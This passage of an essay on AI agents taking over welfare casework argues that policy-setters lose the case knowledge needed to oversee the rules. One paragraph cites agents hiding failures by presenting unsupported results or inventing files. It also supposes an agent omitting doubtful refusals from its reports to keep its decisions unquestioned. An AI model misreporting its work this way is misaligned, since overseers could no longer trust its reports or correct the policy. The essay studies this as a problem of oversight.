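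The hardship agency could develop the same gap. The supplier's engineers know that the agents apply the savings limit literally, but they consider the limit the agency's responsibility. The policy-setter who signed off on the limit accepts responsibility for it, but she doesn't know that it excludes 100 people a year who can't use their savings. The original five could probably meet both requirements, because they remember such claims. Their successors could do so only if reading the log puts them "in a position to understand".

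Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to mean more by that phrase than being able to read a log, which anyone with a password can do. They say that commanders can't be presumed able to assess a complex weapon just because official procedures require it. By the same standard, a policy-setter who has only an afternoon to study refusals that would take months to make sense of isn't in a position to understand them.

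People often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink. A manager who ended all casework, aware of the knowledge the agency would lose, might likewise share the blame for wrongful refusals ten years later. Blaming the manager would do little to help the people refused. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone is able and willing to prevent the harm, as well as to identify someone to blame.

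The loss of case knowledge threatens tracing sooner than tracking, because a good enough agent may keep serving the policy-setters' purposes after they no longer understand what it does.

### Legislatures decide no cases

Perhaps policy-setters can manage without deciding individual cases, as legislators seem to. Parliaments write rules for millions of people and decide hardly any cases, yet few people think this makes legislation erode itself. Schauer even prefers rule-makers who aren't settling a dispute at the time.

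Legislators manage without deciding cases partly because they learn from the people who do. Judges find the gaps in a statute and publish their reasons, and officials tell ministers which provisions they can't apply. Constituents also bring their problems to British members of parliament at regular surgeries, and members of the US Congress employ staff to help people in difficulty with federal agencies. In the model's terms, a legislator learns slowly, but mostly from sources that don't depend on what she already knows, so her knowledge settles at a low level.

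The comparison with legislatures shows that policy-setters needn't decide cases themselves, but it gives no reason to think they can manage without people who do. While the hardship agency had forty caseworkers, its policy team was in much the same position as a legislature. Once AI agents take over the casework, the team can learn about cases only from the letters and appeals.

The agency could preserve some of the legislature's advantages by having people hear the appeals. A single small tribunal would hear every appeal about a blocked account, perhaps ten a year, so it would see enough cases to notice a pattern and could publish its reasons. But it would learn nothing about claimants who never appeal.

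### Agents that report and draft the rules

An AI agent could report problems to the policy-setters as well as log its decisions. For example, it could tell them that last year it refused 100 people who had no access to their savings, draft an exception, and estimate what the exception would have cost. If it did this for every rule that worked badly, the policy-setters would learn about new kinds of claim without deciding any themselves or having to know what to look for in the log.

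Learning about blocked accounts in this way takes no prior knowledge, so such reporting could stop K from falling to zero. The draft would also be fairly easy to judge here, because anyone can see that a person who can't reach her money can't use it. This objection therefore seems right about part of case knowledge. If agents reliably reported, unprompted, the kinds of claim that a rule treats badly, an agency would have much less need for people who had encountered those claims themselves.

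Other drafts would be harder to judge. To decide how much proof to demand from people who say a former partner has blocked an account, a policy-setter needs some idea of how many people would claim this falsely and how many truthful claimants could provide the proof. Without that, she accepts the agent's estimate, and the agent gains the real authority over the decision. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a future in which people can delegate a task but can't accurately judge the result.

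The reports themselves may also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by presenting unsupported results or making up files. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that a subordinate whose aims differ from the boss's does better to keep what he knows to himself, because a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule him. Something similar could happen with an AI agent that has no ambitions of its own. If the supplier trained it to have as many decisions as possible accepted without question, it would score better by leaving doubtful refusals out of its reports.

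The agency could measure this loss of case knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them, and the agency could give its policy-setters whole drafts that are deliberately flawed. For example, a draft might ignore all savings in joint accounts, even those of couples who can both use the money. If the policy-setters approved it, their control over the policy would be only formal. The test works best while someone at the agency can still write a convincing flawed draft.

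### Knowledge that nobody needs any more

The loss of case knowledge may not matter. Few people regret that sailors have forgotten how to find their position by the stars, at least while satellite navigation works. If AI agents judge claims better than caseworkers did, paying people to keep that skill may waste money that could have gone to claimants.

Gan and Gan's model gives this view some support. Their best-equipped organisation lets its staff's skill decline and still makes fewer mistakes overall. They also say that an organisation may need little or no reserve of human skill if it has another good checker, can safely delay its decisions, or can call on outside experts in time. This may apply to the ability to tell a genuine claimant from a false one, which caseworkers probably never learned well.

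Policy-setters need case knowledge every time they revise the policy, so keeping it as a reserve for emergencies isn't enough. If AI agents were also better at deciding what the rules should be, the agency would have a reason to let them write the policy. Whether or not that is a good idea, it would mean giving up policy-level direction, so it can't be a defence of policy-level direction.

Some of the questions also depend on what people want. Suppose someone's money is tied up in a pension that she could draw early, but at a heavy loss. Whether an agency should help her depends on how much the public is willing to pay and what it thinks people owe themselves. Better predictions would help but wouldn't settle the question. The people who decide need to know that such claims exist and roughly what each answer would do, which is far less than a caseworker knows.

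An agency that wrongly decides its knowledge is obsolete can't get it back quickly, either. In Gan and Gan's example, an agency needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 per cent of its skill each year, and can't benefit from new training until the fourth year after it starts. If the agency begins at exactly 1, its skill will have fallen to 0.73 by the last year before the training takes effect. To stay above 1 throughout, it has to begin with more skill than it needs, at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37. The delay would be longer for the hardship agency if no caseworkers were left to teach the new ones.

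### Principles instead of detailed rules

Writing the savings limit takes case knowledge because the rule is detailed. If the policy said only that the agency helps people who have no money they can use, a capable agent would pay the woman with the blocked account, and nobody would have had to foresee her case.

AI companies have moved some way in this direction. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including being faithful to human intent and minimising harm. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision removed much of the detailed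 style guidance.

The new text states the case for principles well. It says that if a model follows instructions only literally, it fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". Blocked accounts are such a case. The text also warns that a model that privately decides what people really want takes the choice away from them. The model should raise considerations they may have missed and leave the decision to them.

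The revision was less of a break than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI removed some guidance but also added some, including several pages on how a model should use what it knows about a user. Guo and Wolfe (2026), who introduced a set of tests for the Model Spec on OpenAI's alignment blog in March, say it changes as the company finds new cases that need specifying. So even people who write broad principles seem to keep returning to cases.

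Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. He also notes that the five values often conflict, which makes the document about trade-offs. Choosing examples that show how to make those trade-offs takes someone who knows where the values conflict.

Nobody has established how much case knowledge people need to write AI model specs. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) say in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing them, and they list eight open problems.

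A broad principle would make the hardship agency's policy easier to write and harder to check. "Money they can use" doesn't settle whether to count an early pension, a car needed for work, or a loan offered by a brother. If the policy-setters don't answer these questions, the agents will answer them 200,000 times a year, and Aghion and Tirole would say that the agents hold the real authority. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that an overseer can intervene only if she understands that action is needed and has the power to act. The policy-setters would still have the power, but they might not know when action is needed.

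The agency could attach decided examples to the principle, as OpenAI does. The most useful examples would be claims that reasonable people disagree about and that the agents might decide either way. The five former caseworkers could probably list thirty such claims in an afternoon, but their successors would have to ask the agents for them.
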